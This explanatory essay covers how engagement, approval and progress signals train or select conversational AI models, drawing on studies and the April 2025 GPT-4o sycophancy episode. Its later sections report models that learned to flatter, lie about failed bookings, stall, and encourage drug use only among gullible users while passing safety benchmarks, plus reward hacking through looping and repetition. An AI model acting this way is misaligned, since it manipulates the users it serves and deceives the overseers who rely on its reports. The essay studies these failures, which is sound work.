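A signal can predict outcomes well among users of one assistant and still be misleading when a company compares two assistants. In the Turkish school, students with better previous grades scored higher in both practice and the exam, so within any one group a high practice score was probably a good sign. But GPT Base raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. A company that had checked only whether the two scores were correlated would have trusted practice scores and chosen GPT Base over a textbook.

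To test a signal properly, researchers would need to assign people to several versions of an assistant, then check whether the signal ranks the versions in the same order as the outcome does. A measure of stalling that passed in tutoring might fail in medical advice, so each kind of use would need its own test.

### Slow, noisy and private

Outcome studies often need many people. When the outcome is simply success or failure, a common rule for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

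people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the usual success rate and d is the difference to detect. If half of patients get a duplicate charge removed without an assistant, detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points takes about 400 people per group. An improvement of 5 points takes 1,600.

For a general assistant, the difference is likely to be even smaller. Suppose a new version raises success by 20 points, but only in the tenth of conversations where its advice affects the outcome. The average improvement is 2 points, and detecting it would take 10,000 people per group. Finding out what happened to 20,000 hospital bills is a major project, whereas a company can record 20,000 thumbs-up in a morning.

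Much of this noise comes from events outside the conversation. The hospital may find the repeated blood test in an audit and refund Ben even though his assistant did almost nothing. Ana may send an excellent letter, only for the office to lose it. Random assignment prevents such events from systematically favouring one group, but they still make a real effect harder to detect.

The records are also private. To check Ana's result, a company would have to connect her conversation to her hospital account, which it should do only with her consent. People who agree to share such records may differ from those who don't. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 932 people began the first survey, 139 qualified to continue, and 52 finished. The researchers received only labels, not the conversations. This protected the participants, but nobody can reread the messages to check the tool's labels.

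Researchers can't ethically assign lonely people to spend six hours a day with a chatbot to see whether it harms them. They can instead randomly offer some heavy users help to cut down, then compare them with heavy users who weren't offered it. This would test the effect of cutting down among people willing to try, who may not be the ones at greatest risk.

The assistant has often changed by the time results are published. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and their study appeared in a journal in 2025. METR's first estimate was out of date within about a year. Findings about people may last longer than findings about a particular model. For example, students will probably still learn little from copying answers, even if the answers get better.

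Researchers also have to choose when to measure the outcome. After six weeks, Ana is better off because she no longer owes the $310. If another faulty bill arrives in two years, she may remember how to dispute it, or she may paste it into the assistant without reading it. A study that ended at six weeks would record the same success in either case.

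## What happens when engagement and approval select or train a model

It takes six weeks to learn whether the hospital removed Ben's $310, but the company knows immediately that he clicked thumbs-up and soon learns whether he came back. It can use these quick signals as a *direct reward*, to score the model's replies during reinforcement learning; as a *filter*, to pick one of several replies the model has written to the same message; or as a *release test*, to decide which version of the assistant everyone gets.

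Suppose an assistant ends 10% of its replies with a teaser, and a filter always picks a reply with a teaser if there is one. If the filter picks from four replies, the user sees a teaser 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If it picks from sixteen, the user sees one 81% of the time. The model hasn't changed, and the company can turn the filter off. But if the company trains the next version to write like the replies picked from sets of four, that version will produce teasers about 34% of the time without any filter, and filtering its replies the same way will bring the figure to 81%.

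A release test can only choose among versions that already exist. If one version uses teasers in 10% of replies and another in 15%, and more people return to the second, the company releases the second. A direct reward can raise the share above 15%, because training keeps increasing the use of teasers for as long as they score well.

### Rewarding conversation length and laughter

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tried direct rewards on small chatbots. They collected about 46,000 exchanges between people and their bots, then looked for signs in the text that people were enjoying themselves. One candidate was conversation length. In a conversation of N turns, reply n earned

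γ^(N−n) × N,

where γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the reward for earlier replies. With γ = 0.5, the discount they used in training, the eleventh reply in Ben's 12-turn conversation earns 6, the tenth earns 3 and the first earns 0.006. Ana's replies earn exactly the same.

People could also vote on individual replies, and the length reward was no higher for upvoted replies. The researchers therefore left that reward out of their main set but trained one bot on it in a follow-up experiment. Testers rated that bot's quality at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 3.11 for the chatbot they had started from.

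To measure laughter, the program counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message. Bots trained on this reward became "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others. The researchers had not asked for this change. They noticed it after training and only then listed phrases, such as "you're right" and "that's a good idea", to measure it. Testers rated the cheerful bots about the same as the original chatbot in the main experiment (2.53 against 2.65) and well below it in the follow-up (1.96 against 3.11).

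A bot with a reward for asking questions showed a cruder failure. It asked nothing but questions, some of them meaningless, such as "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model:

objective = average reward ÷ c − distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the next word differ, and c sets how much the reward counts against it. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences again. But the best bot trained on the combined rewards got a total rating of 12.2 out of 35, compared with 16.0 for the original. The researchers suspected that too little data had left the bots repeating a narrow range of conversations that had once gone well.

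### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers used a filter. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to raise the share of people still using the app after 30 days. Such a slow signal is awkward to train on, so they extracted faster ones from 50 million snippets of past conversations. They call these signals *pseudo-labels* because they come from what users did in the app, including any star ratings they gave, rather than from separate annotators.

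| Pseudo-label | A reply counts as good if | Related metric |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | the user sends at least K more messages | mean conversation length: user messages ÷ sessions |
| No retry | the user doesn't ask for a different reply | retry rate: share of replies that users had regenerated |
| Stars | the user gives it at least a set number of stars out of four | share of ratings that reach that number |

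With K = 2, the first ten replies in both Ben's and Ana's conversations count as good and the last two as bad. The last two replies to Ana told her where to send the letter and what to do if nobody answered, but they count as bad because she then had everything she needed and left. Jaques and colleagues' length reward has the opposite flaw because it gives the most credit to replies near the end, regardless of why the user left.

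Irvine and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts the label a reply will get. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. They then gave each filter to a different group of new users and compared it with no filter over 30 days:

| Filter trained to predict | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
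|---|---|---|---|
| the user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| the user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would normally be active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% makes it about 13%. The filter that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. The gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, but the gap between either of them and 12.1% is less likely to be. So even a company that cares only about retention has a reason not to train on conversation length.

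Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the chatbot wrote. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Star ratings were of limited use because 84% of them were already four stars. A filter that aimed for four stars made no clear difference to conversation length, while one that only avoided replies with one or two stars increased it by 9.8%.

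The experiments used large numbers of real people, which is rare. But a few of the paper's results are still printed as "X%", and nobody asked whether the people who stayed were glad they had. On an entertainment app, staying is at least some evidence of enjoyment. It would be much weaker evidence that an assistant had helped someone with a hospital bill.

### Release tests as a slow form of training

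A long series of release tests works like a coarse kind of reinforcement learning, even though nobody trains the model on the results. In a very simple version of reinforcement learning, each reply gets a reward of 1 or 0. After a 1, training makes similar replies more likely, and after a 0 it does nothing. In a release test, the company scores an entire update this way, keeping it if the metric goes up and discarding it if not. Over many tests, this moves the assistant towards whatever raises the metric. If the metric is retention, that could be better answers, but it could also be flattery, teasers or a reluctance to admit ignorance, even if nobody intended any of them.

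How much selection by engagement or approval shapes a model depends on how many such decisions there are. Choosing between two versions supplies at most one bit of information, and choosing among four supplies at most two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Training a model directly on a reward draws on far more information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward for Meta's AI chatbot built from a million examples of replies that users had or hadn't marked with a "love" reaction.

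Suppose each proposed update is equally likely to make an assistant one step more flattering or one step less. The more flattering updates pass the release test 60% of the time and the less flattering ones 40%, so each test adds 0.1 steps of flattery on average. After 10 tests the expected drift is one step, but chance typically moves the result about two steps in either direction. After 1,000 tests the expected drift is 100 steps, and chance typically moves the result only about 22. Five major updates a year is closer to the 10-test case. Companies also make many smaller changes, but outsiders don't know how many of those go through an A/B test or which metric decides.

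Release decisions also involve more than one number. Before release, OpenAI tests each new model's ability and safety and has experienced staff talk to it, and any of these checks could stop a flattering update. But engineers see which updates win and propose more like them, rather than choosing updates at random, so one test result can influence a series of later versions.

Meta's work on the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger shows how strong the combination of all three routes can be. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained mostly on those rankings supplied the direct reward. Predictions of whether a user would answer within ten minutes, or react with a thumbs-up, helped to filter replies for the next round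 of training, but the researchers found such user signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test against the current one.

The A/B tests measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and *depth*, how much those who used them did so. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Depth excludes everyone who didn't use the characters, a weakness it shares with XiaoIce's average. Nie and colleagues also used A/B tests to choose how Meta would train later models, and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it raised breadth by a further 1.5%.

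Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. In the A/B test, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model, and one symptom was a sharp increase in emoji. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

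The A/B test caught version 12 because people used it less, so it would have missed a version that people used more because it flattered them. The main quality checks that Nie and colleagues list cover emoji, preachiness, needless refusals and several other faults, but not flattery, and none of them measures what happened to the user. Still, their results suggest that optimising for engagement need not make everything else worse. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, partly because annotators marked and rewrote the offending replies.

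### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable involved both a direct reward and a release test. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

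Changes to the reward that are harmless alone can together favor flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If a team adds thumbs-up as a quarter of the total reward, the honest reply still wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If the team also adds a second signal that has the same weight and gives the two replies the same scores as thumbs-up, the primary signal's share falls to half and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Testing each added signal separately would not have revealed the problem.

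OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The automatic tests found no problems, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results and A/B data over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

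OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

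In later reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, usage played a larger part in the decision. They report that engineers made many candidates and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. One, called HH, stood out in the A/B test, partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. The discussion may have taken place outside the formal testing, but neither source makes this clear.

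The cause is less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, and it didn't give the reward's weight or the size of the A/B result. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored also had a problem, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. If the thumbs-up reward was new in April, it can't explain the flattery in March.

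It is unclear how new the thumbs-up reward was. In its shorter statement, OpenAI presents thumbs-up data as something it ordinarily uses to teach its models, but in the longer one it describes the reward as an addition. The programmer Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* under the same title, was surprised that the company had collected the clicks for years but apparently not used them this way before.

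*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for people's well-being, describes the episode as predictable. It argues that when ratings reward affirmation, a model learns to confuse comforting people with endorsing their beliefs. The GPT-4o update fits that argument, but one update that combined several changes can't confirm it.

Some of the approval was real and lasting. Shortly before GPT-4o's planned retirement on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, and that some of them found its successor less in tune with them. A follow-up survey would probably have recorded these users as satisfied. Long-term satisfaction is better evidence than a thumbs-up, but measuring it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem.

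OpenAI did not stop using such signals. In December 2025, as Google's models were catching up, Altman declared a "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described a company that was putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more distant projects. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, added that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". That could repeat the mistake or correct for it, depending on what else goes into the reward.

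### Training on the approval of simulated users

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training with one signal removed, but they can train a smaller model on approval and watch what happens. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. Training then made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

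| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket | not hearing that the booking had failed | lie about it, cast doubt on the trip, or ask for more details |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | a good experience after taking it | leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
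| Politics | agreement | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, developed it too. The booking assistant sometimes asked for more details, a trick Ben would recognise, to put off admitting failure and getting a thumbs-down. It learned to stall because it was rewarded for approval, even though the reward didn't measure conversation length.

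Most real people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users thanked it for this. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the 2% to take drugs while giving everyone else sound advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

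Training on approval favours a model that gives each user the response they approve of. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% only of caution. A model that cautions everyone pleases 98% of users, but one that encourages the 2% and cautions the rest pleases them all. A direct reward scores each conversation separately, so training can teach the model to treat the two groups differently. If a company then ran a release test, it would see approval rise from 98% to 100%, which would support releasing the new model.

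The harmful behaviour didn't show up on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on them as before training. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, much of the harmful behaviour remained, but the benchmark scores improved. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

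Filtering the training data did more. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still picked up harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which both a judge and the user are less likely to object to.

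The model's written reasoning gave little warning, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. In the SPINE tests of sycophancy, a model's reasoning often still contained the correct position after its reply had wrongly agreed with the user. Training on approval may remove that sign of sycophancy.

These experiments all used simulated users. The researchers decided what those users would reward, and they describe the setting about risky first steps as unrealistic. The experiments show only that if some people reward harmful replies, and the model can recognise those people, training can teach it to find and exploit them. That condition is plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, real people gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. But nobody has shown that a company's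 model learned to single such people out.

Meta's published work doesn't settle the question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* turned the "love" reaction into a reward, but users leave that reaction on only about 0.1% of replies, so those who use it may be unusual. Meta also trained on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which is sensible, but those would have to detect harmful replies that look caring, as GPT-4o-mini had to. The seven-day tests of the AI characters compared averages, which would hide a small group of users who got different treatment from the model.

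The experiments also provide little evidence about long conversations. Williams and colleagues used one or two turns in each setting. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models were no more harmful than before. Better training methods might change that.

A company that wants to know whether its model has learned to target people would have to read conversations from the training distribution, group them by type of user, and compare the advice each group received. Judges can do some of this reading where the harm is obvious. Outside researchers can't make this comparison because they don't have the conversations.

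## Turning measures of progress into training rewards

A company could train an assistant by rewarding it for advancing the user's goal instead of for winning approval. The most trustworthy reward would be based on the outcome, but the outcome arrives late and gives one score for all twelve replies, so developers can't tell from it whether the reply about the deadline helped Ana more than the reply about attachments. Developers therefore add small rewards for signs of progress, a practice researchers call *reward shaping*. If these rewards are badly designed, the model can learn to collect them instead of finishing the task.

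### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of what went wrong at first. The rider received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards on half of each circle.

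An assistant could do the same with an estimate of progress. Suppose a judge reads Ben's conversation after every turn and estimates how close he is to his goal, from 0 to 1. The assistant offers a plan, which raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. In the next turn it casts doubt on the plan, and the estimate falls back to 0.4.

| | Estimate | Reward for gains only | Reward for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
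| Offers a plan | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Casts doubt on it | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Whole loop | | 0.2 | 0 |

If the company rewards only gains, the assistant earns 0.2 per loop for as long as Ben keeps replying, so five loops earn as much as taking him from 0 to 1. If the company rewards the net change in his progress, a loop earns nothing because the loss cancels the gain.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Let Φ, the *potential*, be a number attached to each situation, such as the judge's estimate. When an action leads from situation s to situation s′, the bonus is

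F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount that training applies to rewards one step later. They proved that adding this bonus to the original reward never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that a bonus of any other form can change it, unless the developer knows more about the task.

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The assistant can't change the starting value, so its actions affect the total only through γᵀΦ(end).

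The γ in the formula stops the assistant from gaining reward by raising the progress estimate and then letting it fall back. If a reward one turn later counts for 90% as much (γ = 0.9) and the estimate goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back, rewarding the plain difference gives the assistant 0.2 on the way up and takes away only 0.18 on the way down, a net gain of 0.02 per loop. With γ included, the loop totals −0.076, exactly what the assistant would get for leaving the estimate at 0.4 for two turns.

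### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on the developer giving every finished conversation the same potential, normally 0, however it went. Otherwise, without discounting, a conversation that starts at 0 and ends with an estimate of 0.9 collects 0.9 in bonuses, and one that ends at 0.4 collects 0.4. Training would then reward a high final estimate as well as a good outcome. With the final potential set to 0, Ana's assistant earns 1 as the estimate climbs from 0 to 1 and loses 1 when she leaves, so only the reward for the outcome remains.

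So bonuses of this kind can help a model learn from an outcome, but they can't replace one. Without an outcome to reward, every conversation from the same starting point earns the same total, and the model has nothing to learn. The reset also has to apply when training cuts a conversation off after a fixed number of turns, or the model keeps credit for whatever estimate it had reached.

An assistant can also influence the estimate. Suppose it falsely tells Ben that his dispute is nearly settled, and a gullible judge raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8. The assistant keeps the extra 0.4 of reward unless the reset takes it back at the end. The reset doesn't help if the outcome reward comes from the same judge or from Ben's impression of how things went. The theorem also assumes a fixed potential, so it doesn't cover estimates from the model being trained, which change as the model learns.

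The theorem is about the best possible behaviour, and training may stop well short of that. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, the bonus has the same effect as changing the learner's initial guesses about how good each action is. The model therefore learns faster with a good potential than with a misleading one, which starts it with wrong guesses that it has to unlearn. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the reward that the best behaviour would earn from the current situation onward. For Ana, that would be the chance of getting the charge removed if the assistant handled the rest of the conversation as well as possible.

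The practical benefit may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot learning to run and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the results depended less on the size of the bonus. Most successful work in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

### Paying for the same point again

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) proposes GaussianIG, a formula that estimates information gain from a transcript, for evaluating conversations, not for training. Each turn's score is the rise in ½ ln det J, so it is already a difference of potentials, and the intermediate terms cancel when the scores are added up. This cancellation is not enough to prevent exploitation, because the potential never falls and nothing resets it at the end. An assistant can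 keep raising its total score by repeating itself.

A developer might try to stop this by charging for each turn. In the earlier example, where each sentence adds 1 to the precision in its own direction, telling Ben the same point for the k-th time scores ½ ln((k + 1)/k). With a cost of 0.1 per turn, the results are:

| Telling | Score | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| 2nd | 0.203 | 0.103 |
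| 3rd | 0.144 | 0.044 |
| 4th | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 5th | 0.091 | −0.009 |

Repeating the point raises the total reward until the fifth telling. A model with nothing else to add would do best by making the point four times, for a total of 0.40 instead of 0.25. At the method's default setting, where each sentence adds more precision, repetition raises the total until the sixth telling.

A higher penalty per turn could also discourage useful replies. It has to exceed 0.203 to stop the model from gaining reward by making the same point a second time, but the corrected account number in Ana's letter scored only 0.206, so a penalty of 0.21 would discourage the correction. A per-turn penalty also lets the model repeat the point four times within one reply, which would score 0.80 and incur a penalty of 0.1. A per-token penalty would discourage this, but it would also penalise a long letter that Ana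 needs.

False statements need a separate remedy. The formula from He and colleagues includes a quality weight between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which they set to 1 in their tests. A fact-checker could set the weight to 0 for a false sentence, which would remove the reward for that sentence but not penalize the assistant for including it.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A good question often looks worse than an answer until the user replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by what happens after it:

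1. The model writes several possible replies to the same message.
2. For each reply, a simulated user continues the conversation with the model for up to two more turns. The researchers repeat this three times.
3. A scoring rule gives each of the resulting conversations a number, and the average becomes the reply's reward.
4. Training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely.

The scoring rule is

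reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success is scored by comparing the result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The token penalty covers what the user has to read and write. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code at once and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as deleting common words. A judge that rated only the immediate reply scored this reply above a clarifying question. When the researchers simulated the next two turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to code that worked.

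Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared it with the original and with a version that had instructions to ask questions:

| Task | Original | With instructions | Trained | Tokens per conversation, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a reference article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 2,490 → 2,000 |
| Code (% passing tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 1,590 → 1,310 |
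| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 3,400 → 2,370 |

The trained model did better on every task with less text, though it still failed most of the code and maths problems.

The interactivity term needs more scrutiny. For two conversations of equal length, a wrong answer with a perfect interactivity rating gets the same reward as a correct answer with a rating of zero. In the document task, training raised similarity by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the version that had instructions, and raised interactivity by 0.30. If the training judge scored like the test judge, most of the increase in reward came from interactivity. The test judge's instructions give the top rating to an assistant that is "very engaging" and asks all the relevant questions, so a reward meant to measure progress again partly measures engagement.

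Another weakness is that the token penalty stops increasing once a conversation is long enough. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. The average maths conversation was longer than that even after training.

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

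Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Participants judged their own documents. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether anyone would have finished sooner. One participant complained that the trained assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it", as Ben's assistant did.

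### Rewarding questions that uncover missing details

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, reward each question an assistant asks for the missing details it brings out. They took 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant, had language models list what each user wanted, and then removed some of those details from the requests. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "Help me work on this article". Because they knew which details were missing, they could count how many each question recovered.

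Before training, a stronger model that can see the missing details proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. A simulated user answers them, revealing a detail only if the question asks for it. This produces a map of possible conversations, so training itself doesn't need to run a simulated user. A useful question then earns

reward = α × min(new details, cap) + lookahead.

The *lookahead* is the average result of several paths through the map from that point. Each path's result is a measure of how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a penalty λ for every turn. A question that reveals nothing new gets the average lookahead of its alternatives, minus λ.

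Suppose Ben writes only "Help me with my hospital bill", α is 0.1, the cap is two details and λ is 0.05:

| Question | New details | Bonus | Lookahead | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with it, and have you paid? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Have you paid? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Is this about a hospital bill? | 0 | 0 | 0.725 − 0.05 | 0.675 |

Training reinforces the questions that score above the average for their group. A detail counts as new only once, so asking for it again gets no bonus. The cap on the bonus prevents a question that uncovers many details from dominating the comparison. A question that uncovers four details gets the same bonus as one that uncovers two, but it usually leaves fewer turns to penalise, so it still scores higher in the lookahead.

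The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B, using 250 new requests in three versions:

| | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when most details are missing | 2.0% | 47.2% | 91.2% |
| Asks when nothing is missing | 1.6% | 42.8% | 5.2% |
| Final answer's coverage when most details are missing (0–1) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The instructions made the model ask questions more often, both when it needed to and when it didn't. Training taught it to recognize when it needed to ask, which a reward for asking questions could not have done.

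Much of the improvement didn't depend on reinforcement learning. A version that only imitated the best paths through the map asked questions in 85.6% of the vaguest cases and reached a coverage of 0.63. Removing the lookahead from the full method lowered coverage to 0.60, below the imitation-only version's 0.63. Removing the bonus for new details barely affected coverage in these cases, but it reduced the number of details recovered per turn from 0.76 to 0.68 when only the purpose of the request was unclear.

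The simulated users always gave a usable answer to a relevant question and never changed their minds, so Zhang and colleagues describe their results as probably an upper bound. They note that shoppers' preferences, for example, can emerge or change during a conversation. The method also rewards the assistant only for what it learns from the user, but most of what Ana needed was information she didn't have, such as the 18-day deadline.

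### Comparing the next step with and without the user's answer

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, take the test of whether an answer changes what the assistant does next and turn it into a reward that doesn't require a list of missing details. After a conversation, they take the assistant's next action exactly as it wrote it and calculate how likely the model was to write it. They then replace the user's answer with "No information found" and calculate the likelihood again:

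information reward = average over the action's tokens of [ln p(token with the answer) − ln p(token without it)]

Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether she has paid the bill, she says no, and it writes a letter requesting a correction. If each token of that letter had a probability of 0.6 with her answer and 0.3 without it, the question gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. When the assistant asks Ben to paste his bill a second time and he does, its next reply is about equally likely with or without the second copy, so the request gets almost no reward.

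The main reason for adding the information reward is that attempts at the same task often have the same outcome. The training method compares five attempts at a task and reinforces those that do better than average. Early in training, all five had the same outcome in 31% to 42% of cases on two benchmarks, and in 76% to 81% on a third with long customer-service tasks. In those cases no attempt beats the average, so the model learns nothing from the outcome, but the information reward can still show which questions helped.

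When attempts end differently, the method reduces the weight of the information reward. On UserGym, a set of eight interactive tasks, the weight is 0.25 if all attempts end the same way and about 0.13 if their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

On a programming benchmark where the assistant has to find out what its collaborator wants, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.0% of tasks before training and 42.6% after. The best competing training method reached 35.2%. On the customer-service tasks, the trained model still succeeded less than 20% of the time.

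Training on the information reward alone worked poorly. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average of 13 scores across the three benchmarks was 0.326 without training, 0.319 after training on the information reward alone, and 0.481 after training on both rewards. Giving the information reward too much influence also hurt performance, which was stable when the reward's maximum strength was set between 0.1 and 0.5 but much worse at 2.0.

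Without the automatic weighting, broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" became about as common as specific ones among the turns with the highest information reward, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

The reward measures whether an answer changed the assistant's next action, not whether the change was an improvement. If Ana misremembers her account number, her answer will change the letter just as much as the right number would. A teaser could also earn a high reward. The assistant is far more likely to send the promised phrase after Ben's "yes, please" than after "No information found", so the formula would probably reward the assistant for withholding it at first. Only the outcome reward would penalize the teaser, and only if withholding the phrase made the outcome worse.

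### Raising the probability of the right answer

If the developer knows the right answer, the reward can measure whether each step makes it more likely. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, applies this to a model that answers questions by choosing which documents to read. After each document, a separate frozen copy of the original model estimates the probability of the known correct answer:

information reward = ln p(correct answer after reading) − ln p(correct answer before reading)

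If a document raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward rises by ln 4, or 1.39. If a misleading document then lowers the probability to 0.20, the reward falls by 0.69. The GaussianIG score cannot fall in this way. The changes in reward add up to the total change in log probability from start to finish. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities so that the standard stays the same throughout training. If the model in training supplied them, it could raise its reward by becoming more confident without reading anything useful.

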